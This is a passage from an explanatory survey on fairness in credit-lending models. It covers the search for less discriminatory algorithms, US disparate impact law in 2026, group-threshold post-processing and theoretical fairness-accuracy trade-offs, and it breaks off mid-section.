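The most serious objection is that people can choose the model they already wanted and justify it afterwards. Almost any frontier model is best under some weight or limit, so a manager who wants A for its profits can always say that accuracy deserves a weight of 0.9. The Law School case shows how hard this is to detect. The university and the committee changed their weights after seeing the models, and they gave a reason. The final weights would be the same whether they had learned something important about the consequences or the university had used the risk as an excuse to admit fewer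 students from under-represented groups.

Formulas have the same problem, so a better safeguard is to have the manager write down a provisional preference before seeing the frontier and record every later change with its reason. This would not stop anyone from rationalising. But if a manager wrote down a weight of 0.75, saw that it selected B, and then raised it to 0.9 to get A, an auditor could see the change and ask about it.

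## Searching among equally accurate models for the least discriminatory

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black et al. (2024) argue that developers should test whether a smaller gap requires a loss of accuracy before they accept one. A manager who weighs A against B assumes that it does. The argument relies on model multiplicity, the existence of many models with about the same accuracy but different predictions. A developer can train many such models and deploy the one with the least disparity. Black et al. think US discrimination law should require companies to make a reasonable search of this kind. An abridged version, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), attributes much of the belief in an unavoidable trade-off to the unstated assumption that every prediction problem has one correct model.

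Multiplicity can reduce a gap because accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes, regardless of which group they affect. Suppose a rerun of candidate A accepts 14 more creditworthy applicants from group 2 and 14 fewer from group 1, and every other decision stays the same. Accuracy is still 0.86, but the equal opportunity gap falls from 0.18 to 0.09. Each decision changes group 2's acceptance rate more because that group is smaller. The change still harms the 14 creditworthy applicants in group 1 who would otherwise have received loans.

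### Where the alternative enters a lawsuit

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional or explicit discrimination, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without good reason. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe three steps in a disparate impact case:

1. The claimant shows that the practice affects a protected group worse. A rejected applicant might show that a lender approves fewer women than men.
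2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default.
3. The claimant points to a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a practice that would serve the same need with less disparate impact.

The company can be liable if the claimant succeeds at the third step. Disparity here usually means the demographic parity gap, not the equal opportunity gap used in the running example.

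The third step is hard for a rejected applicant, who has neither the lender's data nor the means to train an alternative model. The lender has both and can search before anyone is harmed. Black et al. therefore want the company, not the claimant, to carry the burden of a reasonable search. In June 2024, the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms* asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, to put this expectation in writing. CFPB staff had already stated it orally several times.

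### What a simple search finds

Laufer and colleagues tested how much a lender could gain just by retraining. They used the Adult income and German Credit datasets with three kinds of model. They generated alternatives by retraining each model on random resamples of the training data and, for random forests only, by changing the random seed.

Laufer and colleagues produced 10,000 models for each combination of dataset, model type and method. To imitate a company with a limited budget, they sampled up to 100 of these models at random, picked the one with the lowest disparity on a validation set and scored it on test data. They repeated each search 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the sampled models. Utility is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

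| Dataset | Model and method | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Choice was the least disparate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree, resampling | −0.0453* | −0.0110 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression, resampling | −0.0170* | −0.0189* | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest, new seed | −0.0058* | +0.0130* | 30% |
| Adult | Random forest, resampling | −0.0096* | +0.0119* | 37% |
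| German Credit | Decision tree, resampling | −0.0019 | −0.0008 | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression, resampling | −0.0136 | −0.0061 | 1.8% |
| German Credit | Random forest, new seed | +0.0015 | −0.0032 | 0.4% |
| German Credit | Random forest, resampling | −0.0061 | +0.0034 | 1.3% |

On the Adult data, the search reduced disparity every time, but utility changed too. The chosen logistic regression had significantly lower utility than the average one, so a lender could argue that it isn't an alternative in the legal sense. The random forest results support Black et al. most clearly, because disparity fell and utility rose. But disparity fell by less than one percentage point, and random forests had the largest disparity of the three kinds of model to begin with.

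On the German data, no reduction was significant. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and a starting disparity that was already tiny. As the last column shows, the search picked the least disparate of 100 models about 1% of the time, which is the rate expected from choosing at random.

Even on the Adult data, in 27% to 70% of the repeats, the search did not select the model that later proved least disparate. This matters legally because some scholars have suggested penalising companies that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. A lender who trains 100 models in good faith must reject 99, and one of the 99 will often look less discriminatory in hindsight. Laufer and colleagues advise against such a penalty, which would give companies a reason not to search.

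### Is the search computationally too hard?

A company might reply that nobody can find the least discriminatory model. If applicants fall into 30 kinds and the lender accepts or rejects each kind as a whole, there are $2^{30}$ possible rules, more than a billion. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any rule has less disparity than the current one, with at least the same utility, is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of famously difficult problems, and no such method is known. The proof uses one of these problems, Subset Sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

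The difficulty comes from demanding an exact answer. Laufer and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can get as close to the lowest disparity as the lender likes, although for some NP-hard problems even a close answer is hard to find. A defence based on this difficulty is therefore much weaker if the law counts only alternatives that improve on the current model by some minimum amount. If the lender's model is already within that amount of the best possible one, a claimant can't find an alternative that counts. If a claimant does find a large improvement, the lender probably didn't look hard enough.

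Both results assume that the lender knows exactly how likely each kind of applicant is to repay. Real lenders have only a sample, and the German results suggest that too little data may be a bigger obstacle than too little computing power. (A further theorem in the same paper gives the level of utility above which zero disparity becomes impossible.)

For simple models, an exact search is sometimes possible. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, treat the search over linear classifiers as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the program limits both the false positive and false negative rates and works on a fixed dataset. Its answer is therefore exact for that dataset, but the same model may not be the least discriminatory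 for new applicants.

### When to stop

Sceptics worry that the search has no natural end, so a company could spend any amount of money on it. A financial services blog complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays, Laufer and colleagues quote this complaint in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2026) and offer a stopping rule in reply.

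The company first states two numbers, the cost $c$ of training one more model and the value $b$ of reducing disparity by one unit. If $U_t$ is the true disparity of the model that looks best after $t$ have been trained, the company may stop once

$$\mathbb{E}[U_t - U_{t+1}] \leq \frac{c}{b},$$

where the expectation takes into account the best result measured so far. In words, the next model should be worth less than it costs. If training a model costs \$100 and a lender values each percentage point of disparity at \$10,000, the lender can stop when the next model is expected to lower disparity by no more than 0.01 points.

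The lender can't calculate this expected gain, because it doesn't know how disparity varies among the models it has yet to train. Hays and colleagues put an upper bound on it instead. A central step is to bound the probability that the next model beats the best so far. If $t$ models come from the same random procedure, the next one has on average a $1/(t+1)$ chance of being the best of them all, since each is equally likely to be the best. After 60 models, that chance is 1 in 61. If the lowest disparity so far is 0.05, the next model can lower it by at most 0.05, so the expected gain is at most about 0.0008.

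The actual bound is looser than this average because it must hold with high probability and allow for measurement noise. It also stays valid if the lender checks it after every model and stops at any point. With an ordinary confidence bound, a lender who checked repeatedly could stop when the bound looked good by chance.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public credit and housing datasets with several standard kinds of model. After about 60 models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were extremely small after fewer than ten. This is a good answer to the worry that the search would never end, at least for models that take few resources to retrain. The lender can also give the bound to a court as evidence that more retraining would have been pointless.

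The bound covers only the training procedure that the company fixed in advance. That procedure may be broad, for example picking at random between random forests and neural networks, and it can discard any model below an accuracy threshold. But a lender who varies only the random seed could soon show that trying more seeds would be useless, even though a different set of input variables might have helped a great deal. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their rule settles only one part of what a court would examine.

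The company also has an interest in setting $b$ low. If the lender above valued a point of disparity at \$1,000 instead of \$10,000, it could stop when the expected gain fell to 0.1 points. Applicants would benefit from a longer search, but they have no say in the value of $b$. A regulator could set a minimum for $b$, which would make the rule much harder to game.

### What a claimant can prove

A claimant who gets the lender's data faces the opposite temptation, to propose an alternative that looks better on that data than it would in use. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example, a rule that accepts people in the lender's old data only if they repaid and accepts everyone who has applied since. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. More realistic models can have the same fault, because a flexible enough neural network can memorise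 its training data.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA by projected rather than measured performance. The alternative must be reasonably expected to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with significantly less disparity. Measurements on representative data are a fair guide when the two models are of the same type. But if the lender uses a logistic regression and the claimant offers a complex neural network, the court also has to judge whether the network would do as well on new applicants. No purely numerical test can settle that, so they use a standard of reasonableness.

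Courts must also decide whether to consider data from after deployment. Suppose two models looked identical before deployment, the lender picked one, and later applications show that the other would have had less disparity. A claimant who can use the later data will win with a model that the lender had no reason to prefer, a form of what Black, Gillis and Hall call D-hacking. Laufer and colleagues think courts should use data from before deployment to decide whether the company did wrong. The later data are plainly relevant to deciding which model it should use from now on. Laufer and colleagues leave open how a court should reconcile the two aims.

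Claimants may not need to train a full-size rival model. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen and colleagues (2025) derive a scaling law, a formula that predicts how large models will perform from how small ones do. Theirs bounds the frontier between prediction loss and the demographic parity gap. The claimant trains a few small models on a sample of the data, fits the formula to their results and extrapolates to models as large as the defendant's. If the defendant's model has a clearly higher loss than the formula predicts at the same gap, a better model probably exists.

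This would make the third step far cheaper for claimants, but it relies on extrapolation and requires at least a sample of suitable data. It also shows that an alternative exists without producing one, so someone would still have to train a model if a court wanted to see it working or order the lender to adopt it.

### How much accuracy may the alternative lose?

The definition of "equally accurate" can determine which model the lender in the running example must choose. Under strict equality, the lender keeps A. The accuracy floors discussed earlier would require B if they allow a loss of one percentage point, or C if they allow a relative loss of 5%.

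US authorities have never settled how much a company must give up for a less discriminatory model. According to Hays and colleagues, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. Case law similarly suggests that companies may have to accept some extra cost, but not an unlimited amount, and it doesn't set a limit. Companies can reasonably complain that they don't know what would satisfy a court.

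The lending platform Upstart faced this problem with its own model, which uses machine learning and unusual data, including where borrowers studied, to approve and price consumer loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers from elsewhere. Upstart disputed the finding, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model as an independent monitor.

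Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, found no good evidence that individual variables were standing in for race or sex, but found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. The monitor then searched for alternative models by varying the hyperparameters and the combination of input variables, and found one that would probably have reduced the disparity and still met Upstart's needs. Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future updates rather than that model.

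Upstart accepted nearly all of the procedure, including a search whenever a group's approval rate was significantly below 90% of the comparison group's, but it rejected the monitor's test for acceptable accuracy. The monitor wanted to estimate the range within which the current model's performance was likely to fall, the "Uncertainty Interval", and treat any alternative inside that range as accurate enough. Upstart wanted to measure the difference in performance between the current model and the alternative directly, with the uncertainty in that difference.

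These tests can give opposite results for the lending models. If the validation set has 2,000 applicants, the 95% interval for A's accuracy is 0.86 plus or minus 0.015. B's accuracy of 0.85 falls inside it, so B would be a viable alternative under the monitor's test. But suppose A and B disagree about 100 of the applicants, and A is right about 60 of those. The difference in accuracy is then 0.01 plus or minus 0.0098, which just excludes zero, so under Upstart's approach A is significantly more accurate and the lender keeps it. The direct comparison is more precise because both models are tested on the same applicants and make the same decision about most of them.

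Upstart has the better statistical method for testing whether one model is more accurate than another. The monitor replies that this is the wrong question, because a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter to the business. That seems right, but an uncertainty interval is an odd measure of what matters to a business. If it reflects only sampling error, it shrinks as the data grow. With 20,000 applicants, A's interval would be plus or minus 0.005 and B would fall outside it, although the lender would lose the same amount by switching to B.

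Lenders can avoid this by basing the limit on their own conduct. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders let a model's performance drop by up to a set amount, such as 5%, before they rebuild it, and apply the same limit to less discriminatory alternatives. A lender that accepts a drop of that size in routine monitoring can hardly call it unacceptable when it reduces discrimination.

Upstart replied that it was not an ordinary lender because it depends on money from banks and investors who are sensitive to small errors in predicted defaults and early repayments, so accuracy is what it sells them. The monitor estimated that an alternative model would probably have benefited Upstart directly, but that its effects on the banks and investors might have harmed Upstart. If only defaults counted, the alternative was practically indistinguishable from the current model.

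The monitorship ended with the dispute unresolved. Relman Colfax concedes that a court might side with Upstart, but warns that companies would then rarely adopt an alternative, however carefully they searched. The current model was optimised for the measure used in the comparison, so alternatives often score slightly worse. In the monitor's experience with real credit models, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that multiplicity allows fairness to improve without any loss of accuracy.

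Upstart developed a method that trains the model against an adversary. It told the monitor that the method reduced disparities effectively, but the monitor did not check this claim. Citing operating costs, the company planned to use the method for disparate impact only when a group's approval rate fell below 80% of the comparison group's. Between 80% and 90%, it would generally rely on an older method.

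### US law in late 2026

The legal pressure to search has weakened since Black et al. wrote. A 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The effect differs from one law to another.

| Law | Area | Position on disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Lending | A CFPB rule in force since July 2026 denies that the Act allows such claims; two lawsuits challenge the rule |
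| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including home loans | The Supreme Court allowed such claims in 2015; HUD proposed in January 2026 to remove its regulations on them |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | The Supreme Court has allowed such claims since 1971 |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Programmes with federal funding | The Department of Justice removed the relevant provisions from its regulations in December 2025 |
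| State laws | Varies | Many states still allow such claims |

The change to ECOA matters most for the lender in the running example. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) finalised the rule as proposed, after about 64,500 comments. The Bureau argues that the Act doesn't mention disparate impact and lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The old regulation was based on the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act covers disparate impact, so the Bureau's reading may not be final.

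The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which also describes a lawsuit in the District of Columbia to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October. Both accounts come from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs in the Boston suit, so neither is neutral.

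HUD's proposed rule would do less than its title suggests. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that it would remove the agency's three-step test and leave courts to work out when claims can succeed. Claims under the Fair Housing Act would survive because they rest on the Supreme Court's decision. The rule was still a proposal in late April, and the California Civil Rights Department opposes it in its *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule* (2026). The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI.

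States are partly filling the gap. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. A legal note, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), advises lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, since liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A company that offers home loans anywhere in the country therefore still has a legal reason to look for a less discriminatory model. Whether a company that offers only personal loans has such a reason now depends on the state and on how the two lawsuits end.

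## Training for accuracy and setting the trade-off afterwards

Searching for a less discriminatory model can mean training dozens of them, but another approach needs only one good model. Most models give each applicant a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender accepts everyone above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan, so some researchers recommend training for accuracy alone and then setting the trade-off with a separate threshold for each group. This is a form of post-processing, which means changing a trained model's decisions without retraining it.

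### From scores to group thresholds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out the method for exactly equal rates. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extended it to allow a gap of any chosen size. A lender would use it as follows:

1. Train a model to predict repayment as accurately as possible, and keep its scores.
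2. On data with known outcomes and groups, calculate each group's true and false positive rates at every threshold.
3. Set a permitted gap $r$ and find the thresholds with the lowest error that stay within it.
4. If fixed thresholds cannot match the required rates, decide some cases at random.
5. Lower $r$ step by step from a loose limit to zero. The results trace a frontier.

For the equal opportunity gap, step 3 solves

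$$\min_{t_1,\,t_2}\ \text{error}(t_1,t_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |TPR_1(t_1)-TPR_2(t_2)| \leq r,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two groups' thresholds.

Suppose candidate A accepts everyone with a score above 0.50. The validation set has the usual 1,000 creditworthy applicants and 1,000 who would not repay. Of those who would not repay, 600 are in group 1 and 400 are in group 2. In group 1, A accepts 640 of the 800 creditworthy applicants and 30 of the 600 who would not repay. The table shows the results of keeping that threshold for group 1 and lowering it for group 2.

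| Threshold, group 2 | Creditworthy accepted (of 200) | Others accepted (of 400) | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 124 | 14 | 0.18 | 0.860 |
| 0.45 | 134 | 26 | 0.13 | 0.859 |
| 0.40 | 144 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.857 |
| 0.35 | 152 | 54 | 0.04 | 0.854 |
| 0.30 | 160 | 70 | 0 | 0.850 |

With a permitted gap of 0.10, the lender would use a threshold of 0.40 for group 2. That version of A dominates B, and the last two rows dominate C and E. The numbers are invented, so they show only how one model with adjustable thresholds could replace the whole list. To close the gap completely, the lender would approve 36 more creditworthy applicants and 56 more who will not repay. Accuracy counts rejecting a creditworthy applicant and lending to someone who will not repay as equal errors, but a lender probably would not.

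The full method can also raise group 1's threshold. If a threshold of 0.55 rejected 16 more creditworthy applicants and 14 more who were not creditworthy, it would narrow the gap by two points and add two errors. That is half as many errors per point as in the table's last step, so the most accurate solution may involve some levelling down. A lender who objects to that can keep group 1's threshold fixed.

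Equal opportunity does not require randomisation if the scores are continuous, but equalised odds usually does, because it also requires equal false positive rates. In the table's last row, the true positive rates match, but the false positive rates are 5% in group 1 and 17.5% in group 2. To match both, the lender can set two thresholds for a group, accepting everyone above the upper one, rejecting everyone below the lower one and drawing lots for those in between. This makes decisions less accurate in the group that the model predicts better.

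Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 credit scores from four racial groups, assuming that a loan is profitable if the chance of default is below 18%. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, exact equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

They also proved that if the scores are the true probabilities of repayment, given everything the lender knows about each applicant, no other method can do better than post-processing under the same fairness requirement. For imperfect scores, the extra loss is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$, if the loss for each decision lies between 0 and 1. Here $d$ is the largest difference between the actual and ideal scores in the share of people above a threshold, across all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If $d$ is 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.03. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting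 model is good, and Hardt and colleagues advise collecting better data first where possible.

### Removing the constraint to compare methods

Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on this method. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unsound for two reasons. Post-processing usually enforced a gap of exactly zero, while its rivals left some gap, which is easier. The rivals also often started from a different underlying model, so a better result could come from better scores rather than from how the method handled fairness.

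Candidates A and C are hard to compare because neither dominates the other. Cruz and Hardt would "unprocess" C by choosing the group thresholds that give its scores the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap. If C then reached an accuracy of 0.85, A's scores would look better, since A reaches 0.86 without a limit. The lender could check this by post-processing both models to the same gap.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 test scenarios on six datasets. Five datasets came from a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, and the sixth covered medical spending. In each scenario they trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms. Four were standard methods, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The other 16 paired a standard method with one of five fairness methods that alter the data or the training, including the reductions approach described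 earlier.

They unprocessed all 1,000 models in a scenario, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and lowered its permitted equalised odds gap to zero in steps of 0.01. On the test data, this model matched or dominated all the others at every gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

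Fairness methods can still be useful in training. In the main tests, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method on three of the five census datasets and from ordinary training on the other two. Cruz and Hardt advise developers to pick the best scores, however they obtained them, and set the gap afterwards.

Some of the tests were also easy. When Cruz and Hardt included only the two largest racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five census datasets. The confidence intervals on the medical data were wide, so the comparison could have missed a real advantage for another method.

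### Later tests, including images and text

Newer studies mostly support post-processing but also show how it can go wrong. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's group thresholds in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data. The thresholds narrowed the demographic parity gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it was above 0.2.

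Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, one of which had a single member. The fifth involved a random forest that predicted students' results, whose gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had set its thresholds on the training data, which the forest had fitted perfectly. When the thresholds were set on held-out data, the gap fell to 0.007. In three of the four cases where the gap started below 0.05, the thresholds widened it, but by no more than about 0.02.

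Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained models on synthetic data with noise added to protect privacy. They found that post-processing tended to give more stable trade-offs than changing the data or the training. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a different kind of adjustment after training, which almost exactly matched the results of constrained training.

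A badly chosen target can still do harm. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six adjustments to a model that predicts which college students will succeed, so that advisers can help the rest. One set a threshold for each group so that about half of its students would count as likely to succeed. The true positive rate fell from 0.92 to 0.63 for domestic students and from 0.98 to 0.50 for international students, so the gap doubled and changed direction. The college would also have had to offer help to more than half its students, but it has capacity for at most a quarter. Hardt and colleagues' method was not among the six, and it would not have required the model to label half of each group as likely to succeed.

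Cruz and Hardt left images and text to future work. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) later tried group thresholds on both in *OxonFair*. Their software sets the thresholds on validation data and infers each person's group. The table shows their results for two sets of labels on the CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. The rival is the fairness method with the smallest gap among those trained on the same network.

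| Labels | Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to gender | Ordinary training | 86.7% | 26.4 |
| Related to gender | Best rival | 85.6% | 6.5 |
| Related to gender | Group thresholds | 85.8% | 3.9 |
| Inconsistently labelled | Ordinary training | 83.0% | 21.9 |
| Inconsistently labelled | Best rival | 82.3% | 17.2 |
| Inconsistently labelled | Group thresholds | 82.1% | 2.4 |

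The thresholds dominate the rival on the first set of labels. On the second set, the rival is slightly more accurate but much less fair, and unprocessing would resolve this kind of comparison.

The results for text were weaker. On a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, the thresholds reduced the gap between men and women from 21.4 to 8.5 points and accuracy from 89.8% to 88.5%. The gap had been below five points on the validation data. Using people's recorded groups instead of inferred ones did not reliably help, so Delaney and colleagues mainly blame the small number of positive examples. Post-processing looks promising for images and text, but the evidence is much more limited than for tabular data.

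### When the lender does not know the group

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding. Constrained training can produce a model that needs group labels only during training. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists the need for group labels among the limitations that greatly reduce the practical value of post-processing.

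One reply is to predict the group from the applicant's other data, as Delaney and colleagues do. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) uses the estimated probability of belonging to each group in place of a group label. This works well when the group is easy to predict. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) predicted gender from CelebA photographs with about 98% accuracy, and their trade-offs were very close to those with known groups. An applicant's group may be much harder to predict from ordinary loan data, and people whose group the model predicts wrongly would get the wrong threshold.

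### Group thresholds and disparate treatment

A lender who accepts a score of 0.40 from one group and requires 0.50 from another openly treats applicants differently by group. In the US, this may count as disparate treatment even if it is meant to reduce disparate impact. Lohaus and colleagues cite a 1991 amendment to Title VII that bans different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment-related tests, even for affirmative action. Title VII does not cover loans, but disparate treatment is unlawful in US lending too. EU law gives organisations more freedom to correct indirect discrimination.

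Defenders of explicit group thresholds reply that models trained for parity often treat groups differently too, but less visibly. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that these models do so through other features when those features are correlated with the group. They also generally give a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than explicit thresholds, and they can discriminate within a group, for example against members whose features are less typical of it.

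Lohaus and colleagues found evidence of this in image networks trained with a penalty on the demographic parity gap. They tested how accurately a simple classifier could recover a protected attribute, such as gender, from a network's internal state. The classifier's accuracy tended to rise as the penalty was strengthened in 71 of 72 combinations of task and attribute, and the trend was statistically significant in 62.

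This reply weakens the legal case for constrained training, but it doesn't make group thresholds lawful. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that both approaches are probably unlawful in many US settings. A lender worried about this may prefer the search described in the previous section, which can use group labels to compare finished models without using the labels to decide on individual applicants.

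### Cases where post-processing fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, prove that post-processing can be far worse than training with the fairness requirement. Suppose half of all applicants would repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 95% of them, and payment history alone for 90%, equally well in both groups. The most accurate yes-or-no model accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. Because its decisions depend only on group membership, post-processing can equalise the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which is right half the time. A model that used only payment history would satisfy equalised odds and be right 90% of the time.

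Keeping the scores solves this version of the problem. In the first group, the true probability of repayment is 0.99 for people with good histories and 0.68 for people with bad ones. In the second group, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second accepts exactly the people with good histories.

But Woodworth and colleagues give a second example in which scores don't help. If the model can use only one feature, it will use group membership, and its scores will contain no information about payment history. This could matter for lenders who use very simple scorecards. Woodworth and colleagues recommend including the fairness requirement in training and then correcting the result on fresh data.

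Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models, perhaps because gradient boosting on large tables gives nearly ideal scores. They acknowledge that scores may be further from ideal on smaller datasets. Combining constrained training with post-processing has not clearly done better in practice either. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the combination's results on two tabular datasets generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

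### Someone still sets the gap

Post-processing postpones the choice between accuracy and fairness, but someone still has to make it. The method in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) keeps unfairness below a limit with high probability, but the user has to set the limit. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, instead minimizes unfairness while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy, a threshold that someone also had to choose.

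The choice of data for setting the thresholds can also matter a lot, as Narla's random forest shows. Post-processing lets a lender revise the permitted gap in seconds, for example after consulting applicants or a regulator. But a manager could loosen it just as quickly without telling anyone, so the written record of changes suggested earlier matters here too.

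## Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

A manager who refuses to narrow a gap will often say that doing so would cost too much accuracy. That claim could be about any of three predictors:

- a perfect predictor, which never makes an error;
- the best achievable predictor, which makes the best possible use of what the lender knows about applicants;
- the model the lender has now.

Whether a fairness limit makes a perfect predictor less accurate depends on the fairness measure. A limit can never make the best achievable predictor more accurate, and it often makes it less accurate. But the lender's own model is usually less accurate than the best achievable one, so it may be possible to improve both its accuracy and its fairness.

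### A perfect predictor

As the first section showed, a model that makes no errors has no equal opportunity gap but can still have a demographic parity gap. It has one whenever the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would repay. Laufer and colleagues work out when a lender can close the parity gap without losing utility, which they define as

$$U = TPR - \lambda \times FPR.$$

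Here $FPR$ is the false positive rate, the share of applicants who would not repay but get a loan anyway. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a rise in that rate counts against an equal rise in the true positive rate. (It is not the fairness penalty used in training.)

Their Theorem 1 assumes that group 1 has the higher base rate and that the lender may decide some cases at random. A decision rule with no parity gap and at least the current model's utility then exists if, and only if, the current utility is at most

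$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2).$$

The group sizes are $n_1$ and $n_2$, the base rates are $BR_1$ and $BR_2$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of applicants who would and would not repay.

Suppose group 1 has 600 applicants and a base rate of 0.5, group 2 has 400 and a base rate of 0.3, and $\lambda = 1$. Then 420 applicants would repay and 580 would not. With perfect decisions, the lender accepts 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, and it can close that gap in two ways.

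| Way to close the gap | Wrong decisions | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reject people in group 1 who would repay | 120 | 120/420 = 0.29 |
| Accept people in group 2 who would not repay | 80 | 80/580 = 0.14 |

The formula uses the smaller loss, so $U^*$ is about 0.86. If bad loans mattered three times as much ($\lambda = 3$), accepting the 80 people would lower utility by 0.41. The lender would do better to reject the 120, and $U^*$ would fall to 0.71.

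Any model with a utility above $U^*$ must have some parity gap. With $\lambda = 1$, a utility of 0.93 is halfway between 0.86 and 1, so the gap must be at least 0.10, half the gap under perfect decisions.

Few real models are that good. With the applicant numbers from the previous section, candidate A has a true positive rate of 0.764 and a false positive rate of 0.044, so its utility is 0.72. Its parity gap is 0.25. For those applicants $U^*$ is again about 0.86, which is above A's utility, so some rule with no parity gap has at least the same utility as A. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a company can't defend a disparity just by saying that perfect accuracy and parity conflict.

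But the theorem doesn't show that a lender could find such a rule. The proof starts from perfect decisions and changes some of them, which requires knowing who will repay. A real model has only application records, so it can't distinguish between two applicants with identical records when only one will repay. With A's scores, lowering group 2's threshold to 0.30 narrows the parity gap to 0.10 but lowers utility from 0.72 to 0.70. Laufer and colleagues warn against reading their result as a promise that these models are available or easy to find.

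### The best achievable predictor

The most accurate predictor possible accepts everyone whose probability of repaying, given their record, is at least one half. A fairness limit only narrows the choice of decision rules, so it can't raise the highest achievable accuracy. Two methods from 2026 estimate how much the limit lowers it.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, need only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that the person is a positive case. They use the fact that the most accurate rule within a parity limit is a pair of group thresholds:

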